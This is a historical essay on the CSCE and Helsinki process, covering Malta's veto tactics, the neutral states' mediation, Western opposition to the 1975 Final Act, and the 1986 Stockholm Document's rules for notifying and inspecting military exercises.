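The other states gave in, and Malta settled for a paragraph promising continued contacts on the Mediterranean, with "reducing armed forces in the region" as one of their aims. Cables published by the State Department show how the opposition gave way. The French had been firm, but softened for fear of damaging relations with Arab governments, which were praising Mintoff. The West Germans then decided not to use up their own goodwill with him. Kissinger told the British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, that the paragraph "doesn't mean anything" and that it was ridiculous to hold up the conference over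 it. NATO's members accepted the wording on 12 July. According to Jaeger, governments accepted it with the private understanding that they would never carry it out.

Mintoff's government used the same tactic at Belgrade in March 1978. It threatened to block the agreement to meet again in Madrid (NZPA-Reuter, *Maltese threat delays end of East-West talks*) and won a broader mandate for a meeting of experts on the Mediterranean. CSCE diplomats began to call the end of a negotiation the "Malta week".

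In 1983 Malta demanded a special meeting on Mediterranean security and held out for more than seven weeks. This time the other 34 states decided to hold the closing meeting of foreign ministers and carry out the document without Malta. On 6 September Malta abruptly accepted a Swedish compromise, which dropped the special meeting and left Malta free to propose initiatives that would need the others' approval. The Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe attributed the reversal mainly to the 34 states' decision.

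The decision was a credible threat because the CSCE's commitments were not legally binding, so the other 34 governments could do what a document described even if a veto kept the conference from adopting it. The stakes were also higher than in 1975, when Malta had asked for a phrase that the others could ignore. In 1983 it wanted a meeting, which most of them expected Middle Eastern quarrels to dominate.

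Jaeger calls Mintoff's tactics blackmail, but they delayed the CSCE by only some weeks and added only a few lines of text that nobody meant to honour. A veto by a major power was more serious. The other states could manage without Malta, but an agreement on European security would have had little point without the Soviet Union.

### Consensus minus one

After the Cold War, the participants made an exception to the consensus rule. Their foreign ministers decided in Prague in January 1992 that the CSCE could act without a state's consent if that state had clearly and grossly violated its commitments and had not corrected the violation. The action had to be political, such as a declaration or a suspension, and take effect outside the state's territory. This exception became known as "consensus minus one".

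The states used it within months. In July 1992 the CSCE suspended Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, after the Yugoslav army intervened in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The suspension lasted until November 2000. *From crisis to strategy* (Graef, 2025) judges that it allowed the CSCE to keep a role in the Balkans but had little effect on what Yugoslavia did. The government in Belgrade also used the suspension as a grievance in bargaining. In 1993 it refused to let CSCE monitors stay in Kosovo and two other regions unless Yugoslavia was readmitted, and the monitors had to leave.

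The exception removes only the offending state's veto, so a single loyal ally can still block action against that state, as Belarus can for Russia.

### Were the neutrals decisive?

Historians generally credit the neutrals with helping the states reach agreement. Nuenlist, in *Expanding East–West dialog beyond bloc division*, calls it commonly accepted that they played a crucial role in formulating compromises, and quotes the Swiss delegate Hans-Jörg Renk, who wrote that Switzerland had risen from outsider to central actor in under three years. Renk had a stake in that judgment, but Peter and Wentker (2012), in *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt*, reach a similar view from a survey of newer research, calling the neutrals midwives of the conference and important mediators. The package of July 1974, which ended the deadlock over Basket Three, is probably the best evidence of their role.

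There is also a good deal of evidence that the neutrals depended on decisions made elsewhere. West Germany, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out among themselves the sentence on peaceful change of frontiers. In the summer of 1974 Finland proposed a compromise that the Americans and Soviets had already agreed privately, so it was passing on their agreement more than mediating. The European Community's members were not satisfied with the text.

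Belgrade is the clearest case of the limits on what the neutral and non-aligned states (N+N) could achieve. Gilde finds that they were much better coordinated there than at Geneva but achieved far less. The United States insisted that the concluding document mention human rights, and the Soviet Union refused any mention. On 20 February 1978 the Swiss delegate Edouard Brunner broke with the rest of the N+N and said that a substantive document was out of reach. After the blocs reached an informal understanding, Denmark proposed, on behalf of the European Community, the short text that the meeting finally adopted. In Gilde's view, this showed the N+N that the others could do without their mediation.

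Comparing the Belgrade and Madrid meetings supports the sceptics on the main point. Largely the same states used similar methods at both, but they failed at Belgrade in 1978 and succeeded at Madrid in 1983. The important difference was that at Madrid each side wanted something it could get only from the other. The Soviets wanted a conference on military security, and the West wanted stronger commitments on human rights.

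The two sides already had these aims in the first half of 1981, but although they were willing to trade, they could not write a document together. Neither could easily have adopted the other's draft without appearing to lose. The N+N draft gave them something to amend, and it was still available when they were ready to settle, a year and a half after martial law had stopped the talks. Even at Belgrade, Gilde notes, the main political statements in the final document drew on N+N wording. The neutrals probably made agreement quicker and fuller than it would otherwise have been, but they could not make a superpower want it.

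### Could neutral states do it again?

Graef argued in March 2025 that neutral initiatives could help the OSCE out of its current crisis. He wrote that initiatives by neutral and non-aligned states, and the willingness of major powers to keep dealing with their rivals, had broken earlier deadlocks. He suggested that Malta, Finland and Switzerland, which held the OSCE chair in turn from 2024 to 2026, should begin a co-ordinated political process at the right moment, with talks on military confidence-building and arms control. He added that Western governments might have to reconsider their policy of "no business as usual" with Russia and Belarus.

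Fewer neutral states are available to mediate now. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Yugoslavia no longer exists. Austria, Cyprus and Malta belong to the European Union, which supports Ukraine against Russia. Of the five states that did most of the mediating in the 1970s, only Switzerland is still outside both NATO and the EU.

Switzerland took the OSCE chair for 2026 and made "inclusive multilateral diplomacy" one of its five priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Programme of Switzerland's OSCE chairpersonship in 2026* (2025).

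## Why did many in the West oppose signing the Final Act?

Opponents argued in 1975 that the West was about to approve Soviet control of Eastern Europe and the annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in return for human rights promises that nobody could enforce. The protest was strongest in the United States, where it damaged President Ford. Congress responded by setting up a body to check whether Moscow kept its promises.

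### The case against signing

Americans of Baltic descent feared that a declaration calling Europe's frontiers inviolable would undo the American policy of never recognising the Soviet Union's annexation of the three Baltic states, which it had occupied in 1940. *The Triumph of Principle*, from the Estonian American National Council, recounts that on 23 July of that year the acting American secretary of state, Sumner Welles, condemned the "devious processes" that had ended their independence. The United States went on dealing with diplomats whom the independent Baltic governments had appointed. Leaders of Polish, Ukrainian, Hungarian and other émigré groups compared Ford's coming trip to the Yalta conference of 1945, which many of them blamed for leaving Eastern Europe to Stalin.

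Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go*, titled after a *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 23 July 1975, is the main account of the American opposition. The critics came from both parties. Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California who was about to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said the trip to Helsinki put "our stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, called the agreement "one-sided" and thought the president should stay at home. His alternative was to penalize the Soviets for their conduct, and he had recently pushed through a law that denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. George Ball, who had served in the State Department under Kennedy and Johnson, accepted that the West could not go to war over Prague but objected to drinking toasts to the division of Europe.

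Ford (1975), in *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans of Eastern European Background*, described two kinds of objection when he met émigré leaders on 25 July. Some people feared that the conference would put a seal of approval on Soviet gains, while others considered it a meaningless exercise that might still lead NATO to lower its guard. The *New York Times* had combined these seemingly conflicting objections in June, arguing that Moscow would get what it wanted at once, from the summit itself, while the West would wait years to learn whether the Soviets would carry out their vague promises. The Soviet Union already held the territory and needed nothing more from the West, but its promises on human rights had no value until Soviet officials acted on them.

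A few newspapers disagreed. The *Los Angeles Times* reported a view that the declaration was worth having because other governments could hold the Soviet Union to its rules and reproach it for breaking them.

Conservatives in Europe had similar doubts. In West Germany the Christian Democratic opposition introduced a motion in parliament on 25 July urging the government not to sign, arguing that the ambiguous text would let Moscow present Germany's division as settled. The governing coalition voted the motion down. In Britain Margaret Thatcher, who had led the Conservative Party for five months, objected more to trusting the document than to signing it. In a speech in Chelsea on 26 July, she warned against mistaking the words of a summit for a change in Soviet behaviour, and pointed to the growth of Soviet forces and the jailing of people who spoke freely.

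### The pressure on Ford

The Soviet Union expelled the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn in February 1974 for his writing about its prison camps. On 30 June 1975 he spoke at a trade union dinner in Washington. The unions had invited Ford, but the State Department and the National Security Council (NSC) staff advised him to stay away to avoid offending Moscow. Ford then declined to receive Solzhenitsyn at the White House. His press secretary blamed a crowded schedule, but reporters pointed out that he had found time for the footballer Pelé. One aide, Max Friedersdorf, told Ford that if détente could not survive a meeting with Solzhenitsyn, it would fail over something else. While the White House was reconsidering, Solzhenitsyn called Ford's position on Helsinki a "betrayal of Eastern Europe", which ended the chances of a meeting.

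The White House (1975) counted the president's letters by subject every two weeks.

| Two weeks ending | For the conference | Against the conference | Against "legalizing Baltic borders" | Against not meeting Solzhenitsyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July 1975 | No count | No count | No count | 192 |
| 23 July | 1 | 275 | No count | 1,412 |
| 6 August | 32 | 558 | 2,760 | 617 |
| 20 August | 35 | 236 | No count | No count |

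The letters ran heavily against Ford, but they came largely from an organised minority. Of the 2,760 about Baltic borders, 2,177 were form letters. Another 866 people wrote to ask for more Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union, and the staff counted them as neither for nor against. In the same two weeks, more people complained about a shortage of canning lids (651) than wrote against the conference itself. By mid-August, a television interview with the president's wife, Betty Ford, was drawing ten times as many complaints as Helsinki.

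Ford met sixteen émigré leaders and seven members of Congress on 25 July. The minutes are in the State Department's collection *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*. Ford read a statement that the United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of the Baltic states "and is not doing so now". Paul Dargis of the Lithuanian American Alliance asked him to repeat it in Helsinki, but Ford promised only to consider doing so. Andras Pogany, the leader of an association of Hungarian freedom fighters, told him the trip was a disappointment "and we are Republicans". Aloysius Mazewski of the Polish National Alliance supported the trip with reservations, because he thought staying away would be a greater catastrophe. Congressman Dan Rostenkowski, just back from Poland, reported that officials and people in the street there were excited that Ford was coming.

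The meeting calmed the émigré groups for about a day. Ford's farewell speech at Andrews Air Force Base on 26 July was to include the sentence on the Baltic states, and reporters already had the text. Kissinger thought it would insult the Soviets and insisted that Ford leave it out. Ford did, and the reporters noticed. On 29 July the presidential counsellor Jack Marsh warned the travelling party of "repercussions among the ethnic groups" in a memorandum in the file *Helsinki Trip* (1975). He also passed on requests from two congressmen for a new public statement. Dropping a sentence the press had already seen made it look as if Ford had changed the policy, though he had not.

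### Kissinger's doubts and Ford's reasons

Kissinger privately agreed with the critics that the conference was worth little. He told Ford in August 1974 that the Soviets wanted a substitute for a peace treaty and "more or less have that", according to the minutes in Wikisource's *Ford, Kissinger* (1974). *Concluding CSCE, January 1975–July 1975*, another part of the State Department's collection, records that when the British foreign secretary proposed to begin a January 1975 meeting with the CSCE, Kissinger replied, "Is the CSCE business?" On 25 April he told Ford that "There is nothing in it for us", but that the president had to go if there was a summit.

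Kissinger was interested in what the Soviets would do to get their summit. He told the British that setting it for September would guarantee good Soviet behaviour until then. In July, Denis Clift of the NSC staff drafted a briefing paper for Ford that listed the Berlin agreement and the Vienna troop talks among the gains the West had already made this way.

Ford went to Helsinki partly because other Western leaders would be there and his absence would have divided NATO. He also still wanted an agreement on nuclear missiles with Brezhnev, who had staked a good deal on the summit. Snyder finds that Ford believed in the document too, especially the clause allowing peaceful changes of borders. He told the émigré leaders that Europe would be "no worse off" if the Act failed completely, and that people in the East would gain if even part of it worked. In Helsinki he said that history would judge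 the conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep".

The administration was badly placed to defend the agreement. It had spent years playing down the conference, partly because talk of an end to the Cold War might have weakened support for keeping American troops in Europe. In Snyder's view, it also failed to explain that West Germany's treaties had given the Soviets much of what they wanted on borders before the negotiations began.

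### Did the text recognise the frontiers?

Ford answered the critics that the Final Act was not legally binding, that it allowed frontiers to change peacefully, and that the United States would still not recognize the annexation of the Baltic states. The first point is sound. Clift recorded that the United States had insisted on legal disclaimers more than any other Western government. The text had a clause against registering it as a treaty, and Finland was to send the UN Secretary-General a letter stating that none of the documents was a treaty or an international agreement. But the disclaimers covered the whole text, so they weakened the promises on human rights as much as the one on frontiers.

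The wording also supports Ford's position on recognition. In Principle III the states "regard as inviolable all one another's frontiers" and promise not to assault them. The principle doesn't list the frontiers or accept anyone's title to land. A government can promise not to attack a border without conceding that the territory behind it was lawfully acquired. West Germany had made a similar distinction in 1972, when it affirmed the inviolability of its border with East Germany but refused to treat East Germany as a foreign country. The declaration of principles also ends by saying that it "does not affect" the participants' existing rights and obligations.

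Ford also made a weaker argument, citing the sentence in Principle IV that refuses legal recognition to territory taken by force. That sentence refers to "such" occupation or acquisition, meaning acts that the participants had just promised not to commit against one another, so applying it to the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states in 1940 is a stretch.

The critics had a stronger case about the political effect. Arie Bloed, writing in the Security and Human Rights Monitor, holds that Principle III was meant to recognise the post-war borders once and for all. Kissinger had conceded something close to this in private. According to the Office of the Historian's *279. Editorial Note*, he told Ford on 9 April 1975 that technically the conference added little to the legal status of the Baltic states, then said, "Practically that is not true—that is why the Soviet Union wants it." In public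 the administration made only the legal point, although the people it was trying to reassure were worried about the political effect.

### The 1976 campaign

Reagan carried the issue into the Republican primaries. According to a newspaper report kept by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, he accused the United States of telling the captive nations to "Give up any hope of freedom". Ford narrowly won the nomination, but at the August convention Reagan's supporters proposed an addition to the platform entitled "Morality in Foreign Policy", which passed by voice vote. The addition, printed in the *1976 Republican Platform*, warns that agreements such as Helsinki must not deprive unfree peoples of hope. JTA's *Psychological Harpooning of Kissinger Seen in Approval of Reagan's Morality in Foreign Policy* reported that Ford's side felt it had to accept the text to avoid more hostility from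 Reagan's supporters. Elsewhere in the platform, the party demanded that the Soviet Union carry out the Helsinki agreements, including on emigration, so Republicans were by then treating the Final Act both as a mistake and as a standard to hold Moscow to.

On 6 October, in a televised debate with the Democratic candidate, Jimmy Carter, a journalist asked Ford about Soviet gains, including Helsinki. Ford defended the agreement and then added, "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe". He apparently meant that the United States did not accept such domination, but he stood by his words when the journalist gave him a chance to correct them. Six days later the White House (1976) issued a collection of his earlier statements on Eastern Europe, starting with the one he had read to the émigré leaders in July 1975. Carter won in November by two percentage points. Snyder counts the Helsinki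 controversy among the causes of Ford's defeat, which is plausible because the race was so close, although voters were also considering inflation and Ford's pardon of Nixon.

### How Congress took up compliance

Congress had been watching the negotiations before the summit. On 6 May 1975 Dante Fascell, a Florida Democrat who chaired the House Subcommittee on International Political and Military Affairs (1975), opened a hearing by citing concern about human rights in Eastern Europe, the division of Germany and American troop levels. That August Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman from New Jersey, visited the Soviet Union with a congressional delegation and met dissidents and Jews who could not get permission to leave. On her return she proposed a commission to monitor how the signatories carried out the Final Act. Clifford Case, also a New Jersey Republican, sponsored the bill in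 the Senate.

Kissinger's State Department opposed creating the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually known as the Helsinki Commission, because it would mix legislators with officials and intrude on the executive's conduct of diplomacy. Ford nevertheless signed the law establishing it on 3 June 1976, while he was still fighting Reagan for the Republican nomination. The commission had six senators, six representatives and one official each from the State, Defense and Commerce departments, and Fascell became its first chairman. Under the law, the commission had to monitor compliance with the Final Act, particularly its humanitarian provisions, and the president had to send it a report every six months.

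Critics had complained in 1975 that nobody would enforce the Final Act's promises, and Congress responded by making sure that a commission would at least keep track of violations. An administration that preferred quiet diplomacy could no longer keep Soviet violations out of public view by not mentioning them. The commission held hearings, published testimony from emigrants and dissidents, and sent members and staff to the Belgrade meeting with the American delegation. This is partly why the United States pressed so hard on human rights there.

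### Which predictions came true?

For many years, the critics were right that the Soviet government would not keep its word. Clift's briefing paper reported in July 1975 that Warsaw Pact governments had already tightened discipline at home. In 1977 the Soviet police arrested Yuri Orlov, a physicist who had founded a group in Moscow to monitor compliance with the Final Act, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp.

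Opponents were also right that Moscow would present the summit as a triumph, though they helped it do so. Snyder quotes Harold Russell, a supporter of the conference, who wrote that the Soviets "almost totally recouped" through the North American press what they had failed to achieve at Geneva.

The fear that the West would lower its guard proved wrong. NATO's members agreed in the late 1970s to aim for real increases of 3 per cent a year in defence spending, and in 1979 they decided to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe.

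The central prediction, that signing would make Soviet control permanent, also proved wrong. The United States refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states until they regained their independence in 1991. The Final Act did not lead to a series of recognitions by other countries either. Australia had recognised the annexation in 1974, a year before the summit, but a new government withdrew that recognition in December 1975. Germany united in 1990 by peaceful agreement, as the clause on frontiers allowed. The Final Act did not prevent these changes, though how much it contributed to them is a separate question.

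Reagan changed his mind about the Final Act. In 1975 he had said, "I'm against it, and I think all Americans should be against it." In 1988, as president, he spoke in the hall where Ford had signed it. Many people thought the Act had not worked, but Reagan said, "I believe it has", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Cites Soviet Rights Gains but Calls for More*. By then Gorbachev had been in power for three years and had begun to keep some of the Soviet promises that Reagan was judging.

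## What did the 1986 Stockholm Document require, and how were exercises inspected?

From 1 January 1987, the 35 CSCE states had to give one another six weeks' notice of any land exercise in Europe with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. They also had to invite foreign observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more. A state that doubted that another was following the rules could demand an inspection, and four of its officers could enter the country within 36 hours. The Stockholm Document was the first East-West agreement in which the Soviet Union accepted inspection of military activity on its own territory.

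### The 1975 measures and their record

The Final Act provided for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. Soviet territory stretches far into Asia, so the Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 km of its border with another European participant. States could choose whether to announce smaller manoeuvres and whether to invite observers to any manoeuvre.

Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing in the OSCE's magazine *Security Community*, counts 72 large manoeuvres and 53 smaller ones that states announced between 1975 and 1986. Observers attended 47 of the large manoeuvres and 19 of the smaller ones. The East had a worse record, inviting observers to fewer than half of the exercises it announced, according to written answers to Congress by Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator at Stockholm (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe,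 *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986).

Observers who did attend often learned little. *The Stockholm Talks*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, four days before the Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, lists complaints about defective binoculars and prepared stands from which Western officers could watch only set pieces. Lundin, the Swedish diplomat, recalls a joke that CBM stood for "calorie building meals", because the hosts fed their guests well and told them hardly anything.

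The measures also failed when they were most needed. In September 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging the Polish government, about 100,000 Soviet troops took part in the ZAPAD-81 exercise. Other governments had no right to inspect it. The United States protested that Moscow had not given proper notice, and according to Barry, the Soviets answered that the exercise lay outside the 250 km strip.

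### The four tests of the Madrid mandate

After long mediation by the neutral states, the Madrid meeting adopted a mandate in 1983 that required any new measure to be militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe.

The mandate required the measures to be politically binding, where they had previously been voluntary. It also required "adequate forms of verification which correspond to their content", which left the negotiators to argue about what was adequate. The measures applied to the whole of Europe, including all Soviet territory as far as the Ural Mountains. American and Canadian territory was outside the zone, but the rules covered American and Canadian forces in Europe.

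The mandate covered activity at sea and in the air only if it affected security in Europe and was part of a land activity that states had agreed to announce. The rules would therefore apply to ships supporting a landing in Norway, but not to a fleet exercising by itself in the Norwegian Sea.

### What states had to announce

The table compares the two sets of rules. The 1986 figures come from the text of the Stockholm Document published by the U.S. Department of State.

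| Subject | Final Act (1975) | Stockholm Document (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the border | Everything west of the Urals |
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Amphibious landings and parachute drops | No separate figure | 3,000 troops |
| Troop movements and concentrations | Notice optional | Same thresholds as exercises |
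| Observers | Invitation optional | Invitation required from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Annual calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the next year |
| Very large activities | No restriction | Above 40,000 troops, only if in the annual calendar; above 75,000, only if also forecast a year earlier |
| Alerts | Notice as early as possible | Notice when the troops set out; observers only if the alert exceeds 72 hours |
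| Inspection | None | On demand, up to three a year in each state |

The threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks applied to forces organised as a division, or as at least two brigades or regiments, and exercising under a single command. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that this structural test made the rule easier to verify. An officer in the field can probably identify a division more reliably than count 13,000 people, and tanks are easier to count than soldiers. The figure for landings was low largely because Norway worried about the Soviet forces on the nearby Kola Peninsula.

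A state giving notice of an exercise had to provide its name and purpose, the countries involved, the level of command, and the number of troops from each country. It also had to list the number and type of divisions, and the numbers of tanks, anti-tank missile launchers mounted on armoured vehicles, artillery pieces of 100 mm calibre or above, and helicopters. If it expected aircraft to fly 200 or more sorties (single flights by one aircraft, not counting helicopters), it had to describe the air operations too. It had to give map co-ordinates and dates for each phase, from the first movement of troops to their return. The country where the exercise took place had to send the notice even if all the troops were foreign.

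The annual calendar gave other governments much earlier but less detailed information. By 15 November each state listed the notifiable activities it planned for the following year, with their purpose, area, size and duration, and a 14-day period in which each would start. States could add exercises later but were asked to add as few as possible.

A state could hold an activity involving more than 40,000 troops only if it had listed it in the calendar sent by 15 November of the previous year. It also had to announce any activity above 75,000 troops a year before that calendar was due. The minimum notice depended on the start date and could be shorter than the one and two years that officials described. An exercise of 50,000 troops starting on 1 January needed only 47 days' notice, while one starting on 31 December needed more than thirteen months. For 80,000 troops, the minimum ranged from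 about thirteen and a half months to a little over two years.

Each state could send two observers to an exercise above the observation threshold. Their task was to confirm that the activity was not threatening and matched the notice. The host had to brief them at the start and then daily, give them a map, and let them see the main combat units directly. Whenever possible, they could also visit some units and talk to commanders and soldiers. They could contact their embassies and use their own binoculars, which the host examined first. But the host set the programme, guided the observers through it, and could keep them away from restricted sites.

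### An inspection, hour by hour

Inspectors, unlike observers, went where their own government chose. The document set out the following timetable:

- Hour 0: The inspecting state sends its request to the host. It gives its reasons, the co-ordinates of the area, the preferred point of entry, and whether the team will work on the ground, from the air or both. All the other states are informed.
- By hour 24: The host replies. If its quota is not used up, the answer has to be yes. It may dispute the reasons, but the dispute cannot delay the inspection.
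- By hour 36: A team of up to four inspectors may enter the country, with diplomatic immunity. The host must get them to the area without delay.
- On arrival in the area: A 48-hour period begins. The team may split into two groups and may leave the area and return as often as it likes.
- 48 hours after arrival: The inspection ends. The inspecting state then writes a report and sends a copy to every participating state.

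An inspection could last three and a half days from request to departure, plus the journey from the border to the inspection area. The inspectors brought their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Officers of the host state went with them everywhere, including in the aircraft. The host paid for the inspection itself and provided off-road vehicles.

A host could close military installations and other places to which it normally restricted access, and did not have to let inspectors inside vehicles, ships or aircraft. To stop a government from declaring a whole training ground secret, the document prohibited restrictions on areas where notifiable activities could take place, except for installations, which had to be as small as possible. The inspecting state could not ask to see an area larger than an army would need for an exercise.

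No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state. The Soviet Union, with by far the most territory in the zone, had the same quota as Luxembourg. A government could have tried to use up its quota by having allies inspect it, but in a statement annexed to the document, the states promised not to use their alliances to get around the inspection system.

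### One exercise under all the rules

Suppose a state wants to hold an exercise with 45,000 troops and 900 tanks, starting on Monday 11 September 1989. It expects 250 aircraft sorties and a parachute drop by 2,000 soldiers.

A state planning an exercise of more than 40,000 troops for 1989 must send the other 34 governments preliminary information by 15 November 1987 and include the exercise in its 1989 calendar by 15 November 1988. If it leaves the exercise out of the calendar, it must either cancel the exercise or cut it to 40,000 troops. It can still announce the smaller exercise as a late addition.

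The full notice is due by 31 July 1989, 42 days before the start. It has to cover the air operations, since 250 sorties is above the threshold of 200. The parachute drop is too small to need its own notice, but its 2,000 soldiers count towards the total. The state sends invitations to observers with the notice, and the other governments have until 21 August to reply. If all of them accept, 68 observers will come. Their programme begins when 17,000 troops are taking part and ends when the number falls below that for the last time.

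On 14 September a neighbour's satellites detect columns of tanks 150 km from the announced area. At 8 a.m. the neighbour requests an inspection. The host must reply by 8 a.m. on the 15th and admit the team by 8 p.m. that day. If the inspectors reach the tanks at midnight, they can stay until midnight on the 17th. If they find 9,000 troops and 280 tanks, the host has broken no rule. But if they find two brigades with 320 tanks exercising under one command, the host should have announced them, and every participating government will receive a report of the violation.

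If the exercise had been an alert, in which commanders call out troops without warning them, the host could have sent its notice as the troops left barracks. It would still have had to list an alert of 45,000 troops in the calendar beforehand. With 39,000 troops, it would not have had to list the alert, and if the alert lasted no more than three days, it would not have had to invite observers. A neighbour could still have demanded an inspection, but the inspectors might have arrived when the alert was already half over.

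### How the talks reached agreement

The conference opened on 17 January 1984, at a low point in East-West relations. A week later NATO proposed six measures: an exchange of information on forces, annual forecasts, 45 days' notice of exercises, observers at every exercise, on-site inspection, and better communications. The Soviet Union preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Gromyko dismissed inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections*.

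Soviet commanders had a more specific reason to object. Lundin retells a story from the memoirs of Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet delegation. Grinevsky tried to persuade Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the general staff, that openness would expose NATO's aggressive policies. Ogarkov unfolded a map of recent manoeuvres that showed five arrows pointing into West Germany and shaded areas for nuclear strikes. He explained that Soviet forces trained to attack, and that notices or inspections would reveal their plans.

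The two sides spent about eighteen months arguing over what the conference was for. In 1985 they agreed on a procedure that limited the detailed work to militarily significant and verifiable measures, which excluded the Soviet nuclear proposals. The Soviet Union did get a section reaffirming the ban on the use of force, but Western delegates filled much of it with their own themes, including a promise to respect the ban between allies too, which contradicted the Brezhnev doctrine.

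Western governments also had secrets and habits to protect. Romania and other Warsaw Pact states wanted notice of naval movements, but the United States refused because it wanted its fleets to stay unpredictable. The Madrid mandate supported the US position, and most neutral states accepted that independent naval exercises were excluded. The two sides disagreed about air activity until July 1986, when they agreed to include it only as part of exercises on land.

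NATO also opposed a proposal from neutral states to limit exercises to five times the notification threshold and to 17 days. Barry argued that this would restrict NATO, which held larger exercises, without affecting the Warsaw Pact's normal training. The final document sets no ceiling, but it requires states to announce the largest exercises long in advance. NATO had also wanted an exemption for alerts, so that its troops could practise responding to a surprise attack.

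On 19 August 1986 Grinevsky announced that the Soviet Union could accept on-site inspections. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's successor, came to Stockholm at the end of the month to confirm it. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* reported that he offered two inspections a year, in Soviet aircraft. NATO asked for five, in aircraft from neutral countries. The Soviets proposed requiring notice of exercises starting at 18,000 troops, while NATO proposed 6,000.

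Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, attributes the Soviet decision on inspection to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, and Grinevsky, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience and listened to the negotiators on the spot more than Gromyko had. Hotta finds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 was not decisive. Barry gave a more tactical explanation, that Moscow wanted a further conference on disarmament and could not get one if Stockholm failed. The two accounts are compatible, because Moscow had wanted a further conference before Gorbachev came to power, and that wish had not been enough to produce the concession.

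The argument over aircraft continued almost to the end. NATO feared that a host might supply defective planes to frustrate an inspection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). On 17 September, two days before the deadline, the *New York Times* reported that Washington was prepared to accept Soviet aircraft. Barry told the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe that the leak had an immediate effect on the other side, but he would probably have lost the point anyway. The East could have refused to draft anything on neutral aircraft until time ran out.

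The two governments were to choose the aircraft by mutual agreement, which in practice let the host veto any but its own. In return, the inspectors could choose the route, speed and height within the area, and one of them could check the navigation instruments to confirm that the crew was following the route. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September and adopted the document on the 22nd.

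NATO conceded more than the Soviets did on the size of exercises and failed to get the exchange of information on forces. The document did not even require states to name the divisions taking part in an exercise, which Western governments had been doing since 1975. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* pointed out that the major intelligence services already knew most of what such an exchange would have contained. Smaller states without satellites presumably lost more by not having it.

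### The first inspections

American officers carried out the first inspection at the end of August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. By late April 1988 there had been nine, according to a British defence minister's answer in Hansard (1988). The United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two, while the Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one. The inspectors found no evidence of a breach.

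The Stockholm rules let observers see many more exercises than before. In 1987 alone, eight Warsaw Pact exercises and nine NATO exercises were large enough to require invitations. Under the old rules, by Richter's figures, observers had attended about six a year. Lundin, who attended several exercises in West Germany, noticed that Western commanders worried about foreign officers watching their reinforcements arrive. Some of the visitors from the East had never met a Western soldier. At one exercise, an East German colonel asked a West German tank soldier where he came from, and the soldier said "over there", meaning East Germany.

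Inspections continued in much the same way. From 12 to 14 August 1988, four West German officers inspected Soviet and East German troops south of Berlin. The East German news agency ADN reported the inspection without complaint in *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988). In its yearbook, SIPRI (1989) judged that states had observed the rules, including the right to inspect at short notice, much better than one might have expected. A British minister told Parliament that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the document (Hansard, 1989), and another called challenge inspection "a routine and regular part" of carrying it out (Hansard, 1990).

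Exact totals are harder to establish. The 1988 answer reports two British inspections, but Hansard (1992) lists only two for the whole period since 1987, at Minsk in September 1990 and Moscow in September 1992. The later list may cover only Soviet and Russian territory. Neither answer suggests that Britain came close to using all its inspection rights.

This good record is limited evidence because Gorbachev was improving relations with the West throughout these years, and the Soviet government had no reason to hide preparations for an invasion. The procedure worked between governments that wanted it to, but these inspections did not test it in a crisis like the one in 1981.

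### Objections and replies

The Stockholm Document required no cuts in forces. Its thresholds applied to forces in the field, so a state could keep any number of divisions in barracks near a border without announcing them. Western critics considered this the main defect, because they thought the real danger was the Warsaw Pact's advantage in troops and tanks. *The Stockholm Talks* had cautioned in 1984 that a government could ignore an early warning, and that cuts in forces might do more for security.

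Supporters answered that an army has to leave its barracks before it can attack. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that no state could now mass forces for any purpose without having to account for them promptly and admit inspectors. Barry agreed that the West still needed to know where forces were normally stationed and what they could do. He also expected that experience with inspections would help design the harder checks that a treaty on reductions would need. The supporters' reply is convincing for large movements, but a short attack by units already stationed at the border would have given inspectors much less to observe.

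Members of the Helsinki Commission asked whether 36 hours was too long to wait, since Soviet troops might be in Warsaw or Budapest by then. Barry replied that the Soviets had needed well over 36 hours to prepare their moves against Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. He said inspection would help to deter another such move, but did not claim it would prevent one. Lundin is more sceptical. Because so few inspections were allowed, he thinks they mattered more for showing that states intended to keep their word than for preventing surprise attacks.

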